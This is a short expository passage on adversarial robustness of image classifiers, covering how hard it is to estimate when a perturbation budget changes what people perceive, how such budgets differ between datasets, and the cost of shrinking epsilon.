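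Estimating p is difficult because a search can only show that ε*(x) is small. Finding an altered 3 that people read as a 5 proves that the budget is too large for that digit, but failing to find one proves little unless the search was thorough and aimed at changing people's answers. The result also applies only to the data tested. For example, Addepalli and colleagues put the limit for imperceptible attacks at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for photographed house numbers.

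Reducing ε makes a model's failures more convincing but its successes less informative. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the ℓ∞-trained model kept 55.7% accuracy against the kind of attack it was trained against, but 0.5% against all five kinds together.
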